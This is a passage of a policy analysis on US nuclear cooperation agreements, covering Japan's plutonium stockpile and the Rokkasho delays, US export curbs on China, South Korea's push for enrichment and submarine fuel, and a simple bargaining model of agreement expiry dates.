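The total has fallen by 2.9 tons, or about 6 percent, in eight years. The only way Japan has reduced the stockpile substantially is by burning MOX fuel, and its reactors have burned little of it. According to CNIC, utilities loaded no plutonium in 2020, 0.2 tons in 2021, 0.6 tons in both 2022 and 2023, and none in 2024 or 2025. That is about 1.5 tons in six years, although AP reported in 2018 that four reactors could consume just over 1 ton a year.

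The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, reported that Japan's plutonium stockpile fell for the fourth consecutive year in 2024, from 44.5 tons to 44.4. The 2024 decline came from radioactive decay, which removes about 0.05 tons a year, and not from anything the utilities did. Rounding made the change look larger.

Japan's domestic holdings rose in 2025 because Kansai Electric, which operates the Takahama nuclear plant, received MOX fuel from France containing 1.3 tons of plutonium. The shipment moved existing plutonium from Japan's overseas holdings to its domestic holdings. The utility plans to load about 0.7 tons in the fiscal year ending March 2027 and another 0.7 tons the year after, which should reduce the total again.

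About half of the stockpile is in Britain and will be harder to use. Japan's holdings there were 21.8 tons at the end of 2020 and 21.7 tons at the end of 2025, and decay accounts for the difference. Britain closed its MOX fuel plant in 2011, so the utilities cannot have this plutonium made into fuel there. Japan's Cabinet Office still says that plutonium held abroad will, as a rule, be made into MOX fuel there and returned to Japan, but it does not explain how this would happen in Britain.

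The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) has a smaller stock of plutonium that it cannot use at present. Its *Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026) projects that it will hold 3.6 tons until at least March 2029. JAEA intends to use the plutonium in Joyo, an experimental fast reactor, but in April 2026 it postponed Joyo's restart for the second time, according to Jiji Press's *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* (2026). After restarting, Joyo would use only about 0.1 tons a year, so the stock would last about 36 years.

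### Rokkasho in late 2026

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant will determine whether the stockpile grows again. Japan Nuclear Fuel began building it in 1993 and had moved its completion date 27 times by May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). When the agreement with the United States was extended in 2018, the company expected to open the plant in 2021. The latest postponement, in August 2024, moved completion to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. The company blamed the length of the safety review, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024).

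It will probably miss that date too. Soichiro Miyashita, the governor of Aomori Prefecture, where the plant is, said in the spring that completion "will definitely be delayed", while the national government maintained that the deadline had not changed. In June Kansai Electric told Fukui Prefecture, where Takahama is, that Japan Nuclear Fuel had finished explaining its design rules to the regulator and that no major issues remained. But Japan Nuclear Fuel still needed three or four months to prepare a revised application, which would leave roughly half a year for the regulator to approve it and for the company to complete construction and inspections.

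On 3 July a senior official of the national energy agency told Governor Miyashita in Aomori that completion might be delayed, Kyodo reported. Miyashita asked for a new schedule that the company was more likely to meet. Japan Nuclear Fuel's progress sheet of 28 July shows that the company was still preparing documents for the regulator and that work remained on protection against tornadoes, fires and flooding.

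The production plan the company published in January 2026 assumes completion by March 2027. The next table compares that plan with the utilities' plans and the Commission's forecast. Japanese fiscal years begin in April, and amounts are in metric tons.

| Fiscal year | Spent fuel processed | Plutonium recovered | Plutonium loaded by utilities | Forecast stockpile at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
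| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| 2027 | 70 | up to 0.6 | 0.7 | 43.6 |
| 2028 | 170 | up to 1.4 | 0 | up to 45.0 |
| 2029 | 90 | up to 0.7 | No forecast | No forecast |
| 2030 | 400 | up to 3.2 | No forecast | No forecast |

The Commission thus expects that the stockpile could be larger in March 2029 than it is now. It describes the increase as temporary, because utilities cannot burn the new plutonium until a second plant at Rokkasho, also unfinished, has made it into fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that the plant should produce its first fuel, containing 2 tons of plutonium, in fiscal 2030.

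Whether the increase is temporary depends on how much plutonium Japan's reactors use. Japan has restarted 15 reactors since the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to Nippon.com's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), but only four of them can currently burn MOX fuel. Those four could use an estimated 2.1 tons of plutonium a year, according to a summary of the national reprocessing plan. If they used that much in both 2029 and 2030, and Rokkasho recovered as much as planned, the stockpile would end fiscal 2030 at about 44.7 tons, close to its present level. If they used none, it would reach about 48.9 tons, more than Japan had when the Commission promised to reduce it.

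Full operation would make the imbalance worse. Rokkasho can process up to 800 tons of spent fuel a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. At the company's ratio of fuel to plutonium, this would yield 6.4 tons of plutonium a year, while Nikkei and others give a maximum of 8 tons. Either amount is at least three times what the four reactors could use. To run the plant at capacity without adding to the stockpile, Japan would need many more reactors that can burn MOX fuel. Otherwise the minister would have to keep a very expensive plant running well below capacity.

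### How much did US pressure change?

Most of the fall in the stockpile had little to do with US pressure in 2018. More than half of the fall, 1.6 tons, came that year, as utilities loaded MOX fuel into reactors they had restarted. Ordering this fuel from Europe, having it made and shipping it under guard takes years, so utilities must have arranged the 2018 fuel well before American officials pressed Tokyo that June. The reductions from 2021 to 2023 also came from reactors that utilities wanted to run anyway to generate electricity.

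The delays at Rokkasho affected the stockpile more than either the pressure or the restarts did. If the plant had opened in 2021 and recovered even 3.2 tons of plutonium in one year, it would have added more than Japanese reactors used from 2020 to 2025. It recovered none because it had not passed its safety review. The lack of new plutonium from Rokkasho is therefore weak evidence that the 2018 policy worked, although the policy might have limited production if the plant had been ready.

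US pressure more plausibly affected the rules. Kono's public promise, the reported American demand and the Commission's decision all came within about six weeks, and the new policy addressed American officials' reported complaint. But the Commission was already drafting the policy when the agreement was extended, and Japan had its own reasons to answer foreign criticism of its plutonium. US pressure probably led the Commission to adopt the policy sooner and commit more clearly to a reduction, but the public record does not show what the Commission would have adopted otherwise.

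The 2018 policy has not yet required anyone to give up much. Rokkasho could not produce anything, so the minister has not had to limit its output. If the plant opens and the utilities again load less MOX fuel than they planned, the government will have to decide whether to slow reprocessing or let the stockpile grow. That decision would be better evidence of the policy's effect than the figures since 2018.

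### Should Japan stop reprocessing?

Gilinsky and Sokolski argued in 2018 that Japan should start by keeping the stockpile from growing, which meant abandoning the plan to open Rokkasho. They thought Japan no longer had a good reason to separate plutonium, because breeders had failed there and elsewhere, and that closing the plant would also save it a lot of money. They wanted the United States to say clearly that it opposed the plant, as part of a worldwide effort to end reprocessing. Otherwise, they argued, the United States would be asking the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Iran to forgo reprocessing while allowing Japan to do it on a large scale.

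The Japanese government replies that its program is peaceful and that inspectors can confirm this. The Cabinet Office points out that Japan accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol. In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities, after its inspectors found no sign of diversion or undeclared work.

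This is strong evidence about what Japan has done, but it does not answer the critics' main point, that there would be little warning if a future Japanese government changed its mind. Even if inspectors promptly detected the removal of plutonium from a store, other governments could have only weeks to react. The critics, however, have no evidence that Japan intends to build weapons. How much the stockpile matters therefore depends on how confident one is about Japanese governments decades from now, which is also what the Reagan administration and the auditors disagreed about.

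Tokyo defends reprocessing on economic and environmental grounds. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy* says that it makes better use of imported uranium and reduces the volume and radiotoxicity of the most dangerous waste. Both arguments are weaker without fast reactors. Ordinary reactors can burn recovered plutonium, but this saves only a modest part of the uranium Japan needs, and the spent MOX fuel contains more plutonium and other long-lived elements than ordinary spent fuel. Fast breeders would have used much more of the uranium and could have burned many of those elements.

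Plutonium that Japan leaves in spent fuel now would still be available to recover if future reactors need it. The government could cite future demand for fuel, since in July 2026 it set a target of replacing up to five reactors by the 2040s and as many as 14 by the 2050s, according to a Japan Times article reproduced in nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Those reactors could be built to burn MOX fuel, but they are at least a decade away. The spent fuel at Japanese reactors and reprocessing plants contained about 201 tons of plutonium at the end of 2025, more than four times the separated stockpile, and the fuel's radiation makes that plutonium much harder to divert.

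Waste storage gives Tokyo a more practical reason to continue reprocessing. Prefectures with reactors want the spent fuel removed, and utilities have told them that much of it will go to Rokkasho. Kansai Electric's plan for removing its spent fuel from Fukui depends on the opening of Rokkasho, an interim storage site that it hopes to have by about 2030, and shipments to France for a reprocessing demonstration from fiscal 2027. The 1988 consent covers transfers of this kind to Europe.

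Aomori Prefecture accepted spent fuel on the understanding that the Rokkasho plant would reprocess it. If reprocessing becomes extremely difficult, a 1998 memorandum requires Japan Nuclear Fuel to take steps that include removing the fuel. If Japan canceled the plant, the government would have to persuade Aomori to keep the fuel or find somewhere else to put it. Storing the fuel for longer would be technically simpler than reprocessing it, but a prefecture would have to agree, and the government has not yet chosen a site even for the final disposal of the waste from reprocessing.

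## Changing the terms between renewals: China since 2018 and South Korea since 2025

The US agreement with China runs until October 2045, and the first term of South Korea's ends in November 2035, but practice under both has already changed. Since 2018 Washington has refused to license many exports to China that the agreement would have allowed. President Trump has since 2025 supported South Korean enrichment and reprocessing, which American negotiators had put off ten years earlier.

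### The export policy of October 2018

Energy Secretary Rick Perry announced tighter rules for nuclear exports to China on 11 October 2018, less than three years after the new agreement took effect. The announcement followed a review led by the National Security Council, which included the FBI, the intelligence agencies and several departments. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Measures to Prevent China's Illegal Diversion* (2018) attributes the review to concern about China's efforts to get nuclear material, equipment and advanced technology from American companies. Perry objected to Chinese attempts to obtain technology "outside of established processes" for US-China cooperation.

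Before the announcement, the department had put Part 810 requests to transfer know-how to China on hold because of concerns about military diversion and proliferation. The new policy gave officials a way to decide those requests, so it allowed some exports to resume and ruled others out.

The department's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* sets presumptions of approval or denial for exports. When approval is presumed, officials allow the export if their checks on the buyer turn up nothing damaging; a company facing a presumption of denial can expect a refusal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats these presumptions as advice from the executive branch and makes its own decision, according to its page on the framework.

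| Type of export | Officials presume approval | Officials presume denial |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Extensions for technology transferred before 2018; help with operating safety; technology needed to support the sale of a commercially available item | Most other new technology; technology for small light-water reactors and for advanced reactors of other types |
| Equipment | Parts for the AP1000 and its Chinese version, the CAP1000; identical major parts for the larger CAP1400; small or advanced reactors sold with only the knowledge to install and run them | Parts for the Hualong One, a competing Chinese design; American parts unique to the CAP1400 |
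| Nuclear material | New licenses and extensions | None, apart from sales to CGN |

China General Nuclear (CGN), a state-owned company, was under US indictment for conspiring to steal nuclear technology. Officials deny exports to CGN by default until the US government is satisfied with the company's response to the indictment. They will not approve exports of source code, or of certain engineering and manufacturing techniques, to any buyer in China.

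The 2018 policy treats selling China a reactor differently from teaching it to build one. A Chinese utility could still buy an American small reactor, for example, but not the technology to manufacture more. Westinghouse's 2007 contract had provided both. The policy allowed most of that earlier technology transfer to continue, presumably because Chinese engineers already had the designs and refusing would mainly have hurt Westinghouse.

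Some of the restrictions have a commercial purpose. By default, officials refuse exports of parts for the Hualong One because the design is in "direct economic competition with the United States". Refusing those parts may protect American sales, but it does little to keep civilian technology out of submarines. The Nuclear Energy Institute worried that American companies would lose business under the policy. Daniel Lipman, who had defended the 2015 agreement before Congress for the institute, called for careful implementation to limit the commercial harm, according to World Nuclear News' *NEI to review US-China export policy* (2018).

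### Ford's explanation

Christopher Ford, who ran the State Department bureau that negotiates nuclear cooperation agreements, gives a more specific reason for the change. He writes that China was "illicitly repurposing" Western nuclear design software to support its naval reactor program. Engineers use such software to simulate how a reactor will behave before they build it. Much of the physics is the same in power station and submarine reactors, so software written for civilian reactors could help a naval designer. Such repurposing would also explain why the policy bans source code exports outright.

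In 2015, officials would not say publicly whether China had diverted coolant-pump technology to its submarines. Ford, however, states the software diversion as fact. His account carries some weight because he was in a position to see the intelligence, but he was defending a policy that his administration had introduced. He does not name the software or describe the evidence. He calls the software "Western", so it may not have come from the United States, let alone under the 123 agreement.

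In its announcement, the Energy Department spoke of preventing "illegal diversion" but did not declare that China had violated the agreement. A presidential finding of a material violation would have triggered the export cutoff. Stricter licensing let the administration act on its suspicions without making that finding.

Ford describes the 2018 policy as the "opening salvo" of a broader strategy of denying technology to China. The Commerce Department's restrictions on the technology company Huawei followed. The nuclear restrictions therefore came partly from a change in how the US government saw China generally, and it might have imposed them even if China had kept every promise in the agreement.

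### Restrictions since 2018

In August 2023 the Commerce Department required licenses for more dual-use nuclear goods going to China and Macau. It justified these limits on civilian trade by citing the growth of China's arsenal, which it called "continued nuclear expansion," and China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian industry and the armed forces share technology. Export Compliance Daily's *US Tightens China-Related Nuclear Export Controls* (2023) notes that the department also cited a 2022 Pentagon report on China's nuclear goals.

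At the same time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended a general license that had let companies ship some nuclear material to China without applying for each export. The suspension covered plutonium, enriched uranium, source material such as natural uranium, and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that some reactors use, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Focus on China for new US nuclear export controls*. Companies could still apply for individual licenses to export these materials. The general license for byproduct material, such as radioactive isotopes from reactors, still applied to Chinese buyers other than CGN, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *NRC Suspends General License for Exports of Most Materials to China* (2023).

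In 2025 the Commerce Department went further and suspended licenses it had already granted. Four people told Reuters that the suspensions covered parts and equipment for Chinese nuclear power plants, according to *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Parts to China* (Newsmax, 2025). Two of them said the suspensions affected hundreds of millions of dollars in business. These licenses normally last four years, so an American supplier could hold an unexpired license, under an agreement with twenty years left, and still be unable to ship.

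It is unclear whether the department was worried about diversion. The suspensions came during a trade war, along with restrictions on jet engines, chip-design software and ethane, and Reuters could not establish whether they were part of the trade war. By early July 2025 Washington had lifted the restrictions on chip-design software and ethane and allowed GE to resume sending jet engines to a Chinese aircraft maker. It was still blocking nuclear equipment, according to Mexico Business News' *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China's COMAC*. Officials may have had a separate concern about nuclear exports, or they may only have been keeping those restrictions to bargain with later.

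The 2018 policy was still on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website in August 2026. Public reports do not show whether the Commerce Department has restored the licenses it suspended in 2025. The two governments have kept up a broader trade truce, and in November 2026 China extended its own suspension of some export restrictions until 27 January 2027, according to UA.News' *China extends US export restriction suspension until January 27*.

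How much these restrictions have hurt China is disputed. An analyst affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that American restrictions on chips "have real teeth" but those on nuclear exports do not, because China has replaced so many imported parts. The American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) quotes him from a press article, which also warned that Westinghouse and Emerson, another supplier, could lose the Chinese market. The analyst has reason to play down American pressure, but his claim fits the industry's own 2015 forecast that Chinese companies would make more of the parts for each new reactor.

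### What a refused license cannot change

Stricter licensing affects only exports that have not yet left the United States. China keeps the consents to enrichment and reprocessing that it received in 2015, and the United States cannot withdraw them by blocking sales of equipment such as pumps.

Ending the agreement would have been a blunter way to stop exports. It would have required a year's notice, and the United States would have lost its right to demand yearly reports on the material and equipment already in China. By refusing licenses instead, Washington could keep that right and still choose which sales to allow. Beijing had little basis for calling this a breach, since the agreement did not guarantee it any exports.

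The policy is also easy to undo. Congress did not vote on the restrictions of 2018, 2023 or 2025, and a president who wanted better relations with Beijing could probably relax most of them without a vote. An American supplier deciding whether to bid for a Chinese project therefore has to consider the next administration's policy as well as the agreement's expiry in 2045.

### What Trump offered South Korea

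South Korea wanted more permission, which only Washington could grant. Trump met President Lee Jae Myung in South Korea on 29 October 2025, and the White House published a joint fact sheet on 13 November. The fact sheet combined South Korean investment of $350 billion and tariff concessions with two nuclear commitments.

The commitment on civilian fuel is carefully worded. The United States "supports the process that will lead to" civilian enrichment in South Korea and the reprocessing of spent fuel "for peaceful uses", but only if this complies with US law and is "consistent with the bilateral 123 agreement". Washington also "has given approval for the ROK to build nuclear-powered attack submarines" and will work closely with South Korea on the project's requirements, "including avenues to source fuel". The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment,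 reprocessing, and naval reactors* quotes both clauses and points out that the submarine clause does not seem to commit the United States to transfer any technology or material.

Neither clause changed South Korea's rights. The 2015 agreement already provided a process for deciding on enrichment and pyroprocessing, and by supporting that process Washington did not consent to its result. But the phrase "will lead to" was new. In 2015 Washington had agreed only to make a decision if South Korea asked. The fact sheet is worded as if the decision will be yes, which gives Seoul a strong argument if American officials later try to refuse.

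South Korean officials treated the fact sheet as the start of a negotiation. National Security Adviser Wi Sung-lac told reporters the next day that the two governments needed further consultations "to adjust our existing agreement" (Davenport 2025, *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*).

### A year of preparation and one round of talks

In January 2026 South Korea's foreign ministry formed a group to prepare for talks on amending the agreement to obtain advance consent for low-level enrichment and for reprocessing. The group brought together officials from three other ministries, the nuclear safety regulator, the state reactor operator and two research and control institutes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026). Foreign Minister Cho Hyun and US Energy Secretary Chris Wright met in Washington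 in February and agreed to seek working-level talks promptly, according to The Korea Herald's *FM, US energy secretary reaffirm need for progress on uranium enrichment*.

A senior State Department official told Congress in March that an interagency review was under way, with the Pentagon looking at infrastructure for the submarines and the State Department looking at the possible supply of fuel.

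The first talks took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 June. First Vice Foreign Minister Park Yoon-joo led the South Korean delegation, and Allison Hooker, the State Department's under secretary for political affairs, led the American one. They discussed the submarines as well as enrichment and reprocessing rights, but announced no decision on consent. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, they agreed to work toward substantive results as soon as possible and to set up a way of reviewing progress during the year.

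No second round of talks had taken place by early November. *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reports that the talks had effectively been stalled since June. South Korea's National Security Office acknowledged that delays in the investment projects had held up the talks, although the nuclear commitments do not legally depend on the investment.

Nuclear energy was part of the investment dispute. In September the two governments postponed a memorandum on $200 billion of investment, partly because they disagreed about whether to build Westinghouse's AP1000 or South Korea's APR1400. They also disagreed about South Korean participation in a pyroprocessing business. American negotiators were reluctant to let South Korea take an ownership share and wanted to link reprocessing to South Korean investment in the United States, according to a Korean-language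 report by the news site Newsway (2026). Such a link could be worth much less to Seoul than it sounds, because even if South Korea paid for a pyroprocessing plant in the United States, it would still need consent to run one at home.

At a background briefing in Seoul on 29 October, a US official said he saw "opportunities for collaboration" on enrichment and reprocessing, but that these would need more discussion under the 123 agreement and "there are a lot of issues". Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* reports no timetable or promise of consent. On 30 October, a senior South Korean presidential official said the security negotiations remained on hold.

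Other disputes have strained the relationship. Washington limited the intelligence it shared on North Korean nuclear sites for several months, after reportedly objecting when South Korea's unification minister publicly named a suspected enrichment site in March. The two governments are also arguing over South Korea's penalties against the online retailer Coupang after a leak of customer data. UA.News, relaying the Korea Herald, reported in early December that intelligence sharing was recovering and that Seoul hoped the nuclear talks would resume. Lee and Trump were due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

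### The routes to new consent terms

One route is through the existing 2015 agreement. South Korea could bring a proposal to the High-Level Bilateral Commission and, for enrichment to below 20 percent, seek the written arrangement that the agreement requires. Davenport expects the Commission to define the terms of an acceptable program now that Trump has publicly promised support.

Pyroprocessing would be harder to approve this way, because the agreement also requires the two governments to conclude that it is feasible, affordable and safe from diversion. Their joint study did not show this, and Trump's support does not change its results. The agreement sets no similar test for enrichment, so Seoul could probably get an enrichment decision sooner if it stopped asking for both together.

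Seoul has said it prefers to amend the agreement. An amendment could give advance consent directly and remove the conditions on pyroprocessing. Congress would probably have to review it in the same way as a new agreement. The Democrats' large victory in the November 2026 midterm elections makes that review more difficult for the administration, but a hostile majority would normally still have to override a veto to block the amendment.

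The phrase "consistent with the bilateral 123 agreement" fits the Commission route better than an amendment, because it suggests working within the current text. It doesn't rule out an amendment, since an amended agreement would still be the bilateral 123 agreement. Seoul and Washington could read the phrase differently, much as they understood South Korea's negotiating goals differently in 2013.

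South Korea could in theory avoid needing US consent by building an enrichment plant that used no American technology and processed only uranium with no American connection. Seoul would have to develop the technology itself or find a foreign supplier willing to help. It would also defy the ally whose companies and fuel its nuclear industry relies on. This is probably why South Korean governments have kept asking for US consent instead.

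### Why submarine fuel needs its own agreement

None of these routes could provide fuel for a submarine. The 2015 agreement bars South Korea from using any material it covers "for any military purposes", and powering a submarine is a military purpose even if the submarine carries no nuclear weapons. Park Il, a South Korean foreign ministry spokesman, said in June that the submarines would need a separate agreement under US law. He described the talks on enrichment and reprocessing as "purely for civilian and commercial purposes".

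Seoul has a strong interest in keeping civilian enrichment separate from submarine fuel, because if it asked for enrichment in order to fuel submarines, it would be asking Washington to consent to something the agreement forbids. It now plans to import low-enriched uranium, make it into fuel in South Korea and load it into a reactor designed and built there. The uranium would be enriched to no more than 20 percent, whereas American submarines use uranium enriched to more than 90 percent. Low-enriched fuel is less worrying because South Korea would have to enrich it much further to make a weapon.

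South Korea also needs an arrangement with the IAEA. Article 14 of its safeguards agreement lets it take nuclear material out of ordinary inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion. It must first agree with the agency on how long the material will stay out and under what conditions. South Korea formally notified the agency in September 2026 that it wanted to begin consultations, and the two sides held their first technical meeting on 8 October. VOA's Korean service reports that they will continue technical talks in 2027.

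At the IAEA board meeting in November, China's ambassador called the plan a second proliferation concern after AUKUS, the partnership under which the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. He wanted all IAEA members to discuss the plan and agree before it went further. The State Department rejected this, telling VOA that the IAEA already had authority to negotiate such arrangements with its members. The dispute is not over, because the board will still receive any finished arrangement for what the IAEA calls "appropriate action".

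The most important practical question is who will supply the uranium. The IAEA's November report did not name a country. If the United States supplies it, the two governments will need the separate military agreement. If another country does, South Korea will need that government's consent to a military use, which many exporters would be reluctant to give. The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the allies should settle the supplier, the enrichment level, the form of the fuel, the delivery dates and the treatment of spent fuel in writing. Otherwise the reactor's designers and the diplomats could each wait for the other. South Korea wants to launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s, so it needs to settle these questions soon.

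### Should the United States consent?

Seoul's arguments for enrichment are stronger than they were in 2015, when American officials told South Korea to rely on the world market for fuel. The United States is now trying to expand its own nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, about four times the present level, and has invested around $3 billion in enrichment. Ford writes of a "worrying dependence on Russia" for American nuclear fuel. It is harder to tell an ally with almost no energy of its own to rely on the world market if the United States does not trust that market to supply American reactors.

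South Korea also says that supplying fuel with its reactors abroad would benefit the American companies that work with it. It can point to the IAEA's conclusion, every year since 2007, that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Seoul may also cite the agreement that Washington signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026, after years of debate over whether to require a promise not to enrich or reprocess. Mondaq's *United States Opens A New Chapter In Civil Nuclear Cooperation* describes that agreement as "a negotiated approach".

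The argument for reprocessing has improved less. South Korea still needs somewhere to put its spent fuel, but the joint study did not show that pyroprocessing would work. Dry storage would be quicker, and the 2015 agreement already lets South Korea send spent fuel to France and Britain.

Opponents of consent mostly worry about what a future South Korean government might do. Davenport points out that either technology would allow the country to make material for nuclear weapons, and that South Koreans are openly debating whether to build them. Former President Yoon Suk Yeol suggested that the country might need its own weapons to deter North Korea. In December 2024, while parliament was impeaching him for declaring martial law, the US Department of Energy designated South Korea a "sensitive country", a term it uses for states that pose a proliferation risk. South Korea already has missiles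 powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead.

Lee does not advocate nuclear weapons, but an enrichment plant would outlast his presidency by decades. If a later government decided to build a bomb, it would have trained staff and working equipment. Inspectors would probably detect the change, but Washington might have little time to respond. Davenport adds that the United States' right to demand its exports back would be hard to enforce, and that enforcement could come too late.

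North Korea called the fact sheet a "green light" for the South to become a "quasi-nuclear weapons state". That is weak evidence of danger, since Pyongyang condemns most things the allies do together. The precedent for other governments is still the more serious concern, because South Korea, unlike Japan, would be starting without any enrichment or reprocessing plants.

Enrichment and reprocessing therefore need separate decisions. A limited enrichment plant under continuous inspection would address a real but modest concern about fuel supply. South Korean investment in American enrichment would address some of that concern with less risk, but would leave South Korea dependent on the United States. Approving pyroprocessing now would create a proliferation risk in return for a waste-management benefit that the two governments' own scientists have not established.

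### Who could act alone

The United States did not need China's agreement to tighten its export policy, and the 2018 restrictions took effect the day Perry announced them. South Korea, however, needs US agreement to loosen its terms. A year after the fact sheet, it had the US president's support and had held one round of talks, but it had not received any new consent.

South Korea has much that the United States wants. Its companies build reactors and ships, and its government has promised $350 billion of investment. At the October briefing, the US official called South Korean companies "almost mandatory" partners in American and global nuclear expansion (Park 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). This probably helps explain why an American president supported enrichment in 2025, even though the US concern about precedent was as valid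 as it had been ten years earlier.

But combining nuclear consent with investment also gave Washington a reason to wait, and the talks ran late when the investment did. The same official said that the 123 agreement does not prevent South Korean companies from taking part in American projects, and they are already doing so. The South Korean conglomerate SK is among the largest investors in TerraPower, which is developing an advanced reactor in Wyoming. If South Korean companies keep investing regardless of the talks, Seoul will find it harder to use their help to win Washington's consent.

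## How much bargaining power an expiry date gives, and to whom

Each government's bargaining power at a renewal depends largely on how well it would manage if the talks failed. If they fail, cooperation stops under a fixed expiry date but continues on the old terms under automatic renewal. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this difference matters.

### The model

Suppose that continuing the agreement on its present terms, rather than letting it lapse, is worth 10 to the recipient (the country that buys reactors and fuel) and 4 to the supplier. The recipient has more at stake because a lapse would force it to find new sources of fuel and equipment for its whole nuclear industry, while the supplier would lose some sales and influence.

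If lapse is the default, neither side gets anything without a deal, so they are bargaining over a total gain of 14. Bargaining theorists often assume that two equally patient negotiators split the gain equally, which would give each side 7. The recipient would have had 10 on the present terms, so it would be conceding 3, perhaps by accepting a limit on its plutonium that is worth 3 to the supplier.

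If renewal is automatic, the recipient already gets its 10 and the supplier gets its 4. The supplier can still ask for the limit, but the recipient can refuse and lose nothing, unless it believes the supplier would then terminate the agreement.

When an agreement lapses unless the two sides renew it, the recipient concedes half the difference between its stake in the agreement and the supplier's. An expiry date therefore favors whichever side needs the agreement less, which could be the recipient.

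| Worth to recipient | Worth to supplier | Default outcome | Recipient ends with | Supplier ends with | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | Lapse | 7 | 7 | Recipient concedes 3 |
| 6 | 6 | Lapse | 6 | 6 | None |
| 4 | 10 | Lapse | 7 | 7 | Supplier concedes 3 |
| 10 | 4 | Automatic renewal | 10 | 4 | None, unless the recipient believes a threat |

The equal split is an assumption. The recipient gains from any deal in which it concedes less than 10, and the supplier gains from any deal in which it concedes less than 4. If the recipient convinced the supplier that it would rather have no agreement than a worse one, it could keep all 10. The model is therefore a better guide to which side an expiry date favors than to how much that side will get.

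Under automatic renewal, the two governments can still agree to changes that benefit both. If a plutonium limit would leave the recipient worse off by 1 and the supplier better off by 3, the supplier could offer an export permission in return. But it would have to offer something, whereas under fixed expiry it might get the limit just for agreeing to continue.

### Why a threat to terminate is weak

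Suppose the supplier threatens to end an automatically renewed agreement unless the recipient concedes 3, and the recipient refuses. The supplier can then let the agreement continue and keep its 4, or terminate it and get nothing, and the recipient knows this.

The threat may still win a concession, because the recipient has even more to lose. If the recipient sees a 10 percent chance that the supplier will carry out the threat, its expected loss is 1, so it might concede up to 1 to remove the risk. To get the full 3, the supplier would have to convince the recipient that the chance was at least 30 percent.

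Giving notice of termination would make the threat more serious. If Washington gave Japan six months' notice, the agreement would lapse by default, as it does under a fixed expiry date. But Tokyo could wait to see whether Washington backed down in the fifth month. Even before the notice took effect, utilities would start looking for other suppliers and other allies would wonder about their own agreements.

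A supplier's threat to end cooperation is more credible once cooperation has become bad for it. If evidence of diversion changed its payoff from cooperating from 4 to minus 2, it would be better off terminating. Threats of smaller penalties are also more credible, because carrying them out hurts the supplier less. Since 2018, Washington has penalized China this way by refusing some export licenses while leaving the agreement in force.

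The prospect of losing nuclear cooperation can influence a partner, as the case of the United Arab Emirates shows. Nephew reports that Emirati officials gave access to the best American technology as one reason for promising not to enrich or reprocess. After the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich, the same officials said the risk of losing this access was enough to deter them from renouncing their agreement and starting their own program. However, the Emirates would have had to break a specific promise before losing anything. A supplier's threat to end an agreement is less credible when the partner has kept its promises and is only refusing worse terms.

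### Partners with other suppliers

Negotiations with countries that have no agreement in force are a useful test of the model, because cooperation cannot start until both governments sign. Washington asked several such countries to promise not to enrich or reprocess. The Emirates agreed. Vietnam already had agreements with Russia and Japan to build reactors, and Washington settled for a much weaker statement of intent. Taiwan, which first signed an agreement in 1955, accepted the promise when it renewed in 2013. It was in a poor position to refuse because it depends on the United States for both its security and its nuclear program. The results for Vietnam and Taiwan match the model's predictions.

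Saudi Arabia fits less well. It refused the same promise for years but, according to Nephew, did not seriously pursue other suppliers. He suggests it may have held back to protect its wider relationship with the United States.

The expiry date in Egypt's agreement gave Washington little bargaining power, because Egypt could get its reactors from Russia. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* listed the agreement as due to expire in December 2021, with no renewal terms. Kerr and Nikitin no longer include Egypt among the countries with agreements, so the agreement with Egypt apparently lapsed. Russia had meanwhile agreed to lend Egypt $25 billion toward a $30 billion reactor project, and Nephew writes that Egyptian officials also liked Russia's "no strings attached" approach to nonproliferation.

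One could easily choose numbers for South Korea, China and Japan afterwards that fit whatever happened. A fair test therefore requires separate evidence of what each government would have lost.

### South Korea: similar stakes

South Korea generated about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power in 2015, so it had good reason to avoid a lapse in the agreement. But American companies also needed South Korean ones. Kim and Hibbs described the two countries' nuclear industries as "deeply interdependent". According to Orta, the South Korean manufacturer Doosan made the steam generators for the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

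South Korea probably had more freedom in buying fuel than in exporting reactors. Orta reports that Russia supplied 45 percent of South Korea's enriched uranium imports in 2024. She also lists Canada and Australia as large suppliers, although neither has a commercial enrichment plant, so the exact shares are doubtful. Still, South Korea bought so much from Russia that it could have kept its reactors running for some time without American fuel. Its reactor exports were more exposed because its designs relied on American technology.

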